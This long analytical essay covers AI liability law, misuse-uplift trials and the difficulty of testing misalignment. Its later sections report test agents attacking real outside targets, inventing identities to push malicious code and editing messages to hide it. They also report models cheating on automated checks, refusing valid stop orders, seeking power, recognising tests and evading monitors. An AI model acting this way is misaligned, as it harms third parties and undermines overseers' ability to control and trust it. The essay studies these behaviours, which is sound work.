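The article finds all six so clearly present that "it isn't a close call".

The question looks closer than that. Courts weigh the factors, and the third, that reasonable care can't eliminate the risk, is hard to show for the July incidents. In 1990 the judge Richard Posner refused to apply the doctrine to a leak of toxic acrylonitrile from a railway tank car, because careful maintenance would have prevented the leak and negligence law was therefore adequate. Anthropic's false assurance to its models was also preventable. The test runs by the UK's AI Security Institute that the article describes fit the factor better, because agents exceeded their instructions even though the testers had allowed internet access on purpose. A victim's lawyers can plead both that reasonable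 care would have stopped the agents, which supports negligence, and that it would not have, which supports applying the doctrine, but a court can't accept both about the same test. The more recent *Restatement (Third)* also confines the doctrine to physical harm, which stolen data probably isn't.

### Animals with known tendencies

The oldest rules about harm from something that acts without legal intent are those on animals. Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for any injury it inflicts, even if the cage was strong. The keeper of a dog is strictly liable only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the dog had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. A previous bite is the classic evidence, but a habit of lunging at visitors may be enough.

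Courts therefore dealt with dispositions (what something tends to do in given circumstances) long before AI, without measuring them. They relied on the animal's record and the keeper's knowledge of it. If courts applied the dog rule to OpenAI, they would have to decide whether what one team saw in late May counted as the company's knowledge. It might well count, because courts usually attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. Anthropic would have a better case over its earliest incident, in April.

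The comparison works less well when a developer replaces a model. A dog keeps its record for life, but a developer may retire a model within months and argue that the record does not carry over to its successor. But hundreds of agents can run on copies of one model, so one agent's conduct is better evidence about the others than a dog's bite is about its littermates. Developers also shape a model's dispositions more directly than most owners shape a dog's. OpenAI found that its training had reinforced attempts to probe the limits of the test environment, and that this may have contributed to what happened in July.

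Many legislatures did not want to wait for a first bite. California's Civil Code makes owners liable for dog bites whatever the dog's history. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 went further and restricted whole types of dog, including the pit bull terrier. When the government added the XL Bully at the end of 2023, its official description included a minimum height of 20 inches at the shoulder for an adult male. Lawmakers were worried about aggression, but they gave officials a physical measurement to check. The RSPCA, an animal-welfare charity, objects that a dog's type is a poor guide to whether it will bite. The rule is still a threshold aimed at a disposition, and an official can apply it before anyone gets hurt. Britain had years of recorded attacks to draw on when choosing which dogs to restrict, whereas the public record of AI agents breaking into companies barely goes back to the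 spring of 2026.

### Consumer protection and public nuisance

Officials have so far relied more on consumer-protection law, which covers a company's statements and practices and usually requires no proof of intent. The FTC can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important. It can also act against unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

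The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating the industry. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced no action against either company, according to Infobae. If it acts, it will have to say what the companies should have done. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data-security programme, because the order set no standard clear enough to enforce.

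California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of promising strict controls and constant oversight while it tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua. OpenAI reported the incidents itself, and not all of them were attacks on outsiders.

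The first claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A claim under the "unlawful" part depends on a violation of another statute, so one based on computer-crime law would raise the same problem of proving intent. The "fraudulent" part is simpler, because the state need only show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. Penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement as a violation could produce a far larger total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh.

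A deception claim depends on what the company promised, so a developer could reduce its legal risk by promising less. SB-53 limits this strategy by requiring safety frameworks, but developers still write the contents themselves.

For the public-nuisance claim, which does not depend on promises, California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the community shares. It argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Nuisance law is flexible enough to cover new dangers, and in 2017 a California appeals court used it to hold manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for homes. That flexibility also makes the outcome hard to predict. A judge could order OpenAI to change its testing without deciding whether the models were misaligned, but would have to decide how much isolation and monitoring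 is enough. When the state filed its suit, no court had ruled on either claim. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it takes misalignment seriously and has strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

### Whether existing law is enough

An adviser at the security company KnowBe4, writing in TechRadar, argues that an agent's autonomy creates no gap in the law. A company decides what its agent can reach, which tools it has and who watches it, and those decisions can be judged whatever the agent then does. On this view, a company that blames "misconfiguration" comes close to admitting carelessness. Aaron Rieke, a former FTC official on the Washington panel, also said that lawyers will pursue the company rather than the model.

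This argument is mostly persuasive for break-ins like those of July. The victims know who hurt them, the developers can pay, and the companies' own reports contain much of the evidence. Critics agree that developers should answer for their agents but doubt that existing law will make them do so. Leopold wants executives to face prison. The Mondaq article calls negligence an "impossible standard" for systems whose decisions nobody can explain, though the warnings at OpenAI suggest that the standard can be met in at least one case. ITWeb reports that more than 20 state attorneys general have asked Congress to regulate large AI models. One of them is California's, who is suing OpenAI under existing law but does not seem to think that law is sufficient.

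Liability also works poorly as a substitute for a threshold. It is decided only after an injury, so a developer planning next month's test can't know how much containment will satisfy a jury three years later. It is weakest for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. The Washington panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which has governed liability for American nuclear accidents since 1957. An insurer would need to estimate how likely a given model is to misbehave. The panel expected that to be difficult, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses, which could lead to many claims at once.

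## Uplift over a baseline as a measure of misuse

An insurer that covered misuse would at least know to estimate uplift, which is how much more damage attackers do with a model than without it. Most companies' weapons thresholds refer to uplift in some form. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for two reasons. Using the word presupposes that AI helps, though a chatbot can also mislead people or slow them down, and safety researchers and workplace researchers use the word for different questions.

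Marginal risk is a closely related idea. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the risk that openly released models add to what closed models and older technology, such as search engines, already make possible. It criticises much misuse research for showing that a model could give dangerous information without checking whether a web search gave the same. In practice, uplift studies measure how well people do at a task, while marginal risk also depends on society's defences. A criminal may write far better scam emails with a model's help, but the marginal risk is small if spam filters still catch them.

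### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose a common unit for misuse thresholds, the expected harm per year. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

E[H] = N × P × h

The expected harm per year from one type of attack is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from one success. AI's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, added up over all types of attack.

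Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year to shut down a hospital network, and each success costs $50 million. If 1% of attempts succeed without AI, the expected harm is 100 × 0.01 × $50 million, or $50 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 2%, the expected harm is $100 million, so AI has added $50 million. Now suppose the model also attracts newcomers, and attempts rise to 150. The expected harm becomes $150 million, and the added harm doubles to $100 million. A trial that compares people with and without the model can estimate the change in the success rate, but not how many more people will try.

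Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning and acquiring an agent to delivering it and avoiding detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage because an attacker has to get through all of them. With invented figures for three stages, a novice might have a 50% chance of making a sound plan, a 2% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 10% chance of delivering the result, which gives a 0.1% chance of success overall. A model's help with planning could at most double that, to 0.2%, while its help with the laboratory work could raise it as much as fiftyfold, to 5%.

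The choice of which stage to test therefore matters a great deal. Anterola and colleagues report that models now score near the maximum on questions about planning, while evaluators have no agreed AI test for turning an agent into a weapon or delivering it. They also warn against relying too much on the difficult stages to stop an attacker, because there may be several routes through some of them and laboratory automation could make others easier.

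### Trials in biology

The early trials tested planning. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation published an experiment in which 15 teams played attackers planning a biological attack. Teams were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. It found at most a mild improvement in accuracy over the internet alone, which was not statistically significant, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Both results concern models from 2023, and the RAND experiment had too few teams to detect anything but a very large effect.

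*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the end product. They had equipment and materials but no instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The researchers published their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

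The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine completions are too few to conclude that AI doesn't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard sample-size calculation, a reliable test for a doubling from 6.6% would need at least 250 people in each group.

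Other results from the trial suggest some benefit. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded against 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate is more informative than the headline comparison, but less trustworthy than a planned analysis because they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished.

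Tests done entirely on a computer give a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The groups were small, with ten people answering all the written questions, but an effect of this size is unlikely to be chance. The smaller effect in the laboratory makes sense, because someone who gets answers about a procedure from a model still has to carry it out by hand, and both groups in the Boston trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

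### A trial with a cut-off

The trial closest to what a regulator would need comes from Amazon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some had only the internet, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Scientists and terrorism specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had been written or revised with the model.

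Gupta and colleagues set their criterion for "material uplift" before collecting the data. The model had to raise the average score on at least one measure of quality by a statistically significant amount of at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met the criterion, and biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. Amazon then added training and filters aimed at radiological weapons, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the limits when they tested it again.

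The graders also rated the quality of the model's instructions, and judged 19% of the biological conversations and 69% of the chemical ones to be expert-level or better. The model would therefore have exceeded a threshold based on what it can explain in all four fields, but it exceeded a threshold based on what people did with the explanations in only one. People's results seem the better basis, since they are closer to the harm, but they are much more expensive to collect. Nobody could ethically try the plans, so the graders had to guess whether they would have worked.

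According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic has also used a numerical threshold, treating a doubling of participants' scores on laboratory protocols as a warning signal. Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so it is unclear whether the true effect of Opus 4.5 was below the threshold.

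### Novices as stand-ins for attackers

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and novices are not very good at it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them. In the Boston trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to a model, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. A patient attacker might learn to ask better questions, or use software that lets a model work through a task in many steps, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes as a way to get more out of a model than it provides by itself. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their result as a worst case.

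The conditions of a trial can also make an attack look easier than it is. The Boston participants had a working laboratory and materials, and did not have to hide from anyone. They also had models without safety filters, although this advantage may be small, since nearly 90% of participants in the computer-based study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

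Students paid by the hour are poor substitutes for terrorists. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed commuters in Tokyo with sarin in 1995, had trained scientists among its members, and its attempts with anthrax and botulinum toxin still failed. A group like that would start with much more expertise than the novices in these trials and might get more or less help from a model than they did. Anterola and colleagues say that because so many tests use novices, evaluators know little about how much models help experts, the people whom companies' higher thresholds concern. Novices are a reasonable choice for testing a threshold about novices, such as OpenAI's, but a regulator should not extend the results to everyone else.

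### Which baseline

Every uplift figure depends on what the comparison group can use. Amazon gave its comparison group ordinary internet search, while the baseline in Google's framework is a world without generative AI. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies instead measure risk relative to their competitors.

A good argument for doing so is that withholding a new model would protect nobody if attackers can already download a rival's model that is at least as helpful. This is marginal risk in its strictest form. However, the baseline rises with every release. If ten companies release models one after another, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the last, together they multiply it by 2.6. In the hospital example, the success rate would go from 1% to 2.6% and the added harm would reach about $80 million a year, without any single release coming near a doubling.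 Stelling and colleagues warn that comparisons with competitors could let standards weaken across the whole industry.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem but gets harder to use over time. OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Search engines have since added AI answers, which Hong and colleagues had to block for their comparison group. Four of the group's 76 members admitted using AI anyway. In a few years, it may be hard to find students who know how to research a problem without a chatbot.

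A legislature could use a fixed baseline to decide when the technology as a whole needs safeguards and a moving one to decide whether a particular release makes things worse. A single threshold can't do both. The companies have not agreed on a baseline, or even on which risks need a threshold. As of July 2026, the wording that Anterola and colleagues compare was as follows:

| Company | Lower biological threshold | Cyber threshold | Stated baseline |
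|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | Tools of 2021 for biology, none for cyber |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources, with added harm "at severe scale" | Uplift in high-impact attacks, with added harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
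| Anthropic | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds towards weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | None | None in the wording |

The biological thresholds cover similar people and similar weapons. The cyber thresholds differ more, because OpenAI's depends on what a model can do and Google's on how much harm results. Anthropic used to list cyber operations as a possible threshold but said that neither the cut-off nor the safeguards were clear. It dropped the category in its February 2026 policy without settling either.

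Two models released that April show the difference a cyber threshold makes. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as "High" and introduced the safeguards its framework requires. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. Anthropic could still restrict the model, but no cyber threshold obliged it to.

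Even a threshold that a company keeps may be of little use in classifying models. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes its lower biological threshold. Anthropic added that many existing models already give significant help on a literal reading of its higher threshold, and that it would probably revise the wording.

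### No number for biology

Anterola and colleagues tried to derive minimum thresholds that all the large companies could share. Their threshold for automated AI research is based on the speed of progress rather than harm. For biology, they gave up on setting a number because sophisticated attacks are so rare that there are no observed rates of attempts, success or casualties. Experts can estimate these rates, but nobody can check the estimates against events.

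They also looked for a test that could serve as an indicator. It had to leave room for better models to score higher, be accepted outside the company that built it, and cover the whole path to an attack. None of the tests they examined met all three criteria. The best was the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems. The leading models score about 52% on it and human experts about 22%, so these models would already exceed a threshold set at expert level. But the test covers only one stage of an attack, and the Boston trial suggests that good answers translate into finished laboratory work only to a limited extent.

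They instead describe a threshold that somebody could set later. It would apply if a model raised the chance of a successful attack by some factor fixed in advance, perhaps two, according to experts' estimates combined by computer simulation. The increase would have to come from the difficult physical stages, because most of the room for improvement in planning is gone. This is sensible, but the cut-off would depend on a panel's opinions about events that have never happened, so a company that disliked the result could find other experts.

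### Assumptions behind the cyber figures

Cybercrime is common, so there is more data to put into the formula. Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, which tricks people into giving up their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that AI adds 20% more attempts and that 12% of these added attempts succeed, for an extra $19.2 billion in losses. Across all ten kinds of attack, they calculate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion in losses a year if anyone could use it.

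They acknowledge that these figures are their own assumptions, apart from the overall total and the test results. The way they combine the figures also raises doubts, because their estimate for a model that never completes the simulated attack is still $49.9 billion. Almost three-quarters of the headline figure is therefore unrelated to the ability the test measures and comes mainly from assumptions about phishing and other common crimes.

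The calculation also counts only the extra attempts that AI causes. If the existing 80 million phishing attempts also succeeded 12% of the time, that would add another $16 billion. In the hospital example, where the number of attempts stays at 100 and the success rate doubles, the same method would give zero added harm. The general formula does not have this fault, and a later version of the calculation could correct it. Other choices raise the estimate. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI gives defenders no help, and calculate that strong defensive gains against common crimes could lower the total to about $31 billion.

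Estimates of how well safeguards work also rest on assumed values. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a benchmark borrowed from state law, a company would have to cut attackers' access to about 1.5% of what it is when anyone can use the model. By one estimate, checking customers' identities and monitoring them could do this. Replacing the assumed values in that estimate with measured ones would require audits of how often impostors pass the checks and how often users evade the monitoring.

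Because the dollar figures are so uncertain, the proposed threshold rests on the test alone. A model would cross it by completing the 32-step attack even once within a fixed compute limit. The limit is necessary because models get further with more compute. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the threshold marks a real change in what models can do. Anyone with access to the simulated network could check the result.

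Anterola and colleagues require the bottom of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run can't decide the result. This doesn't work, because under the method they specify, a single success in any number of runs puts the bottom of the interval above zero. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time would have an 18% chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and an 87% chance in a hundred. Requiring the bottom of the interval to be above 5% would solve this, and on the April results Mythos Preview would still cross the threshold while GPT-5.5 would not. But someone would have to justify the 5%, and Anterola and colleagues chose zero partly to avoid that argument.

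### How measurable misuse is

Misuse can be measured as a difference in performance. A regulator could require a trial that specifies the people, the tools available to the comparison group, the task and the size of improvement that counts. Amazon's trial shows that a company can do all of this before it releases a model. The size of the resulting harm can't be measured in biology, and can be measured only very roughly in cybercrime, so legislators would have to choose the cut-off without anything like the crash records behind the drink-driving limit. They may get better data for cybercrime as incidents accumulate, and testers can repeat a simulated attack whenever a new model appears. By contrast, the Boston results came out six months after the last session, when the models tested were no longer the newest.

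When the evidence is this imprecise, the result depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a law set the threshold at a doubling of a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The best estimate from the Boston study is 1.4, with an interval that runs up to 2.62. On that evidence, a regulator could not show that the models were above the threshold, nor could developers show that their models were below it. Amazon's criterion puts the burden on whoever claims uplift. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-5, treating the model as having reached its "High" biological threshold while saying it had no definitive evidence of this.

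## Why a model's dispositions are harder to test than its capabilities

Uplift trials measure a capability, which is what a model can do when testers elicit its best performance. A threshold for misalignment would have to measure a disposition, which many researchers call a "propensity". In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests of whether models will misbehave as "still nascent".

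### What one result proves

A capability test can be informative whether the model passes or fails. If a model completes a 32-step network attack once, it has the ability. A failure is weaker evidence, but testers can strengthen it through elicitation, such as adding tools, allowing more attempts or training the model on similar tasks. If the model still fails, a criminal with fewer resources probably can't make it succeed either.

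One bad act proves that a model is disposed to act that way in at least some circumstances. AISI got such proof by accident in a hacking exercise, which it ran 122 times on seven models between 25 and 28 July 2026, with live internet access and without the filters that normally block cyber misuse. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that in ten of the runs an agent acted against real targets outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer rejected. When someone called out the activity in public, the agent edited its earlier messages. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

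The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) is an average across seven models, not the rate for any one of them. Five of the models never attacked, but that doesn't prove much, because they might have done so in a longer run or a harder exercise.

Elicitation brings out more of a model's capabilities, but it replaces the dispositions that testers want to observe. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether models seek power while doing routine computer maintenance. To check that their method could detect power-seeking, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges and keep going when told to stop. Their automated grader flagged all 40 of these runs, which shows that Gemini follows instructions and that the grader can recognise blatant cases. Without the instructions, the corrected rate for the same model was 5.6% of tasks.

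A model's dispositions can also distort capability tests, because a model might deliberately do badly on them. Testers can partly counter this by training the model on the task, which can bring out ability it has held back. They have no comparable way to make a model reveal how it would behave when unobserved.

### Ten thousand clean runs

Suppose a company runs a new model 10,000 times in realistic settings and sees no bad act. If the model's true rate of bad acts per run is p, the chance of getting 10,000 clean runs is:

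(1 − p)^10,000

The chance of a clean record over 10,000 runs falls to 5% when p, the chance of a bad act on each run, is about 3 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the clean record rules out only rates higher than that. The usual shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs. If customers then run the model a million times a day, as many as 300 bad acts a day would be consistent with a perfect test record. To lower that limit to one a day, the company would need three million clean runs, and it would have to start again after any change that might affect the model's behaviour.

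A clean test record is a poor guarantee against any rare event, whether or not AI is involved. Car regulators have faced this problem with self-driving cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they cause deaths no more often than human drivers do. American regulators let the cars onto public roads long before anyone had driven that far, and since 2021 they have required companies to report crashes.

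The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which is often false for AI agents. In AISI's exercise, one agent left account credentials online that agents in later runs found and used. The *SysAdmin* results have a milder version of the problem. Azarm and colleagues found no power-seeking by the model Grok 4 Fast in 400 tasks, which would rule out rates above 0.75% if the tasks were independent. But the model did the tasks in 40 conversations of ten tasks each, and what it did in one task could affect the next. If only the 40 conversations count as independent trials, the limit rises to about 7%.

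### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also a poor guide if behaviour changes outside the test. For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the test would never have revealed this. Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

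Evaluation awareness is common enough to measure. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people.

This matters only if awareness of being tested changes how a model behaves. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues examined this the same year in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found evidence that this awareness made models act covertly less often, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use. The tests can't show how much.

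In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They looked for sabotage of safety research and tested whether the models could distinguish the simulation from real deployment. Good conduct is stronger evidence of a model's dispositions when the model hasn't noticed that it is being tested. Testers often look for signs of awareness in the model's written reasoning, but *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that future models may learn to leave things out of that reasoning.

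Evaluation awareness also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated the July incident by recreating the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, but it gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

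A developer could argue that such a model is no more dangerous than someone who shoots people in a video game. This argument is somewhat persuasive when testers have told the model that everything is simulated, as Anthropic had before its models broke into three organisations. It is much weaker when the model has reached that belief through its own reasoning, because the same reasoning could lead it to attack real people, and in July it apparently did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, though a company facing a penalty would contest it.

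### The rates that testers have found

Researchers have nevertheless begun to measure how often models take harmful actions that nobody requested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* describes a test in which a model gets a hacking challenge in each of 100 varied scenarios. The testers record whether it launches a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on anyone unrelated to the challenge. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives figures that AISI reported in September 2026 for simulated attacks of this sort. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with only 100 runs per model, chance would very rarely produce so large a gap, so a test like this can rank models.

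The rates were lower in *SysAdmin* because the work was more ordinary. Azarm and colleagues put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them jobs such as creating a user account with limited access. They recorded power-seeking when a model acquired resources, evaded oversight or resisted being stopped beyond what the job required. An example would be a model that created the account but also gave itself administrator rights without a password.

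The automated grader flagged 51 of 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of these, or 1.4% of all tasks, and rejected the other 11. They checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the grader had passed, found no mistakes and assumed that the rest were also fine. If the grader wrongly passed 1% of those 2,749 tasks, the true count would be about 67.

More than half of the 40 cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tended to start the next job in the queue before anyone assigned it. Azarm and colleagues attribute some of its conduct to hallucination rather than strategy. Someone drafting a threshold would have to decide whether to count behaviour that results from confusion, which nobody intended but which is very different from an attempt to gain control.

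The testers also recorded two behaviors that they left out of the power-seeking figures. One was cheating on each task's automatic checks, for example by writing a fake program that gave the expected answers. The other was refusing an instruction to abandon the task.

| Model | Power-seeking, share of tasks after correction | Cheating on checks, average score from 0 to 1 | Refusing to stop, average score from 0 to 1 |
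|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.022 | 0.713 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.084 | 0.340 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.009 | 0.029 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0.027 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.018 | 0.295 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0.005 | 0 |

Each column has a different worst model, and the last column is hard to interpret. Partway through a run, the testers sent the model a security alert that contained an agreed code and told it to stop work. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts. Its reasoning was that the code had appeared in its original instructions, so an attacker could have copied it, and that a real alert would have come through a more trusted channel. The testers had no way to use that channel mid-conversation. A bank might praise an employee for such suspicion, but a regulator worried about loss of control would see a system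 that ignored a valid order to stop. If the regulator's view is right, Opus 4.6 is the hardest of the seven models to control, but otherwise it is unremarkable.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, combine many measurements into one score. They use 29 tests to rate each model on misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), and then multiply:

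score = M × C × E

They multiply the three ratings because they think loss of control requires all three factors. A model with ratings of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 would score 0.04. A model with a motive rating of zero would score zero however capable it was, so an error in measuring motives could hide high ratings on the other two factors.

Huang and colleagues then checked the score against 400 simulated cases, in which a model failed if it achieved a harmful aim without a monitoring system noticing. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. With so few models, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval from roughly 0.54 to 0.95. Five of the 13 models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for about a third of the variation.

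This is better evidence than a list of worrying incidents because it shows that scores from simpler tests can predict conduct in longer ones. Capability alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2 despite a similar capability rating. However, the score predicts conduct in other simulations, which Huang and colleagues built from the same list of traits. The failure rates also depend on the monitor, an older model called GPT-4.1. A better monitor would catch more misconduct and lower the rates without changing the models' motives.

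### What a regulator would still need

There is no agreed set of scenarios for testing dispositions. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, each company used its own in-house tests, as Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. The choice of scenarios can greatly change the result. In *SysAdmin*, models sought power in 8.7% of the tasks that took them 16 to 20 steps, against 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. A company could therefore lower its model's rate by choosing easier tasks. A model may also look well behaved because it is weak or gives up early. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record partly because it gave up on hard tasks, and a more persistent successor might not have as clean a record.

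A standards body could fix the scenarios, but it would then have to decide whether to publish them. Developers could train their models on published scenarios, and the models might come to recognise them. If the scenarios were secret, a developer whose model failed would have trouble checking whether the test was fair. Breath tests avoid this dilemma because knowing how the machine works doesn't help a driver lower the reading. Testers could keep the scenarios secret and publish only the method for generating them. That would make fairness easier to check, but a model could still recognise the scenarios' style.

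AISI's results also don't show where to set the cut-off. A limit of 10% on its simulated attacks would separate GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra, but so would 7% or 25%. Misuse thresholds have the same weakness, as the debate over a doubling of novices' success showed. For misalignment, the risk also depends on how often real use resembles the test, which the test doesn't measure. Suppose customers run a model a million times a day and it attacks outsiders in 6.3% of runs that resemble AISI's scenarios. If one run in 100,000 resembles them, the model would attempt an attack every day or two. If one in 1,000 does, it would attempt 63 a day.

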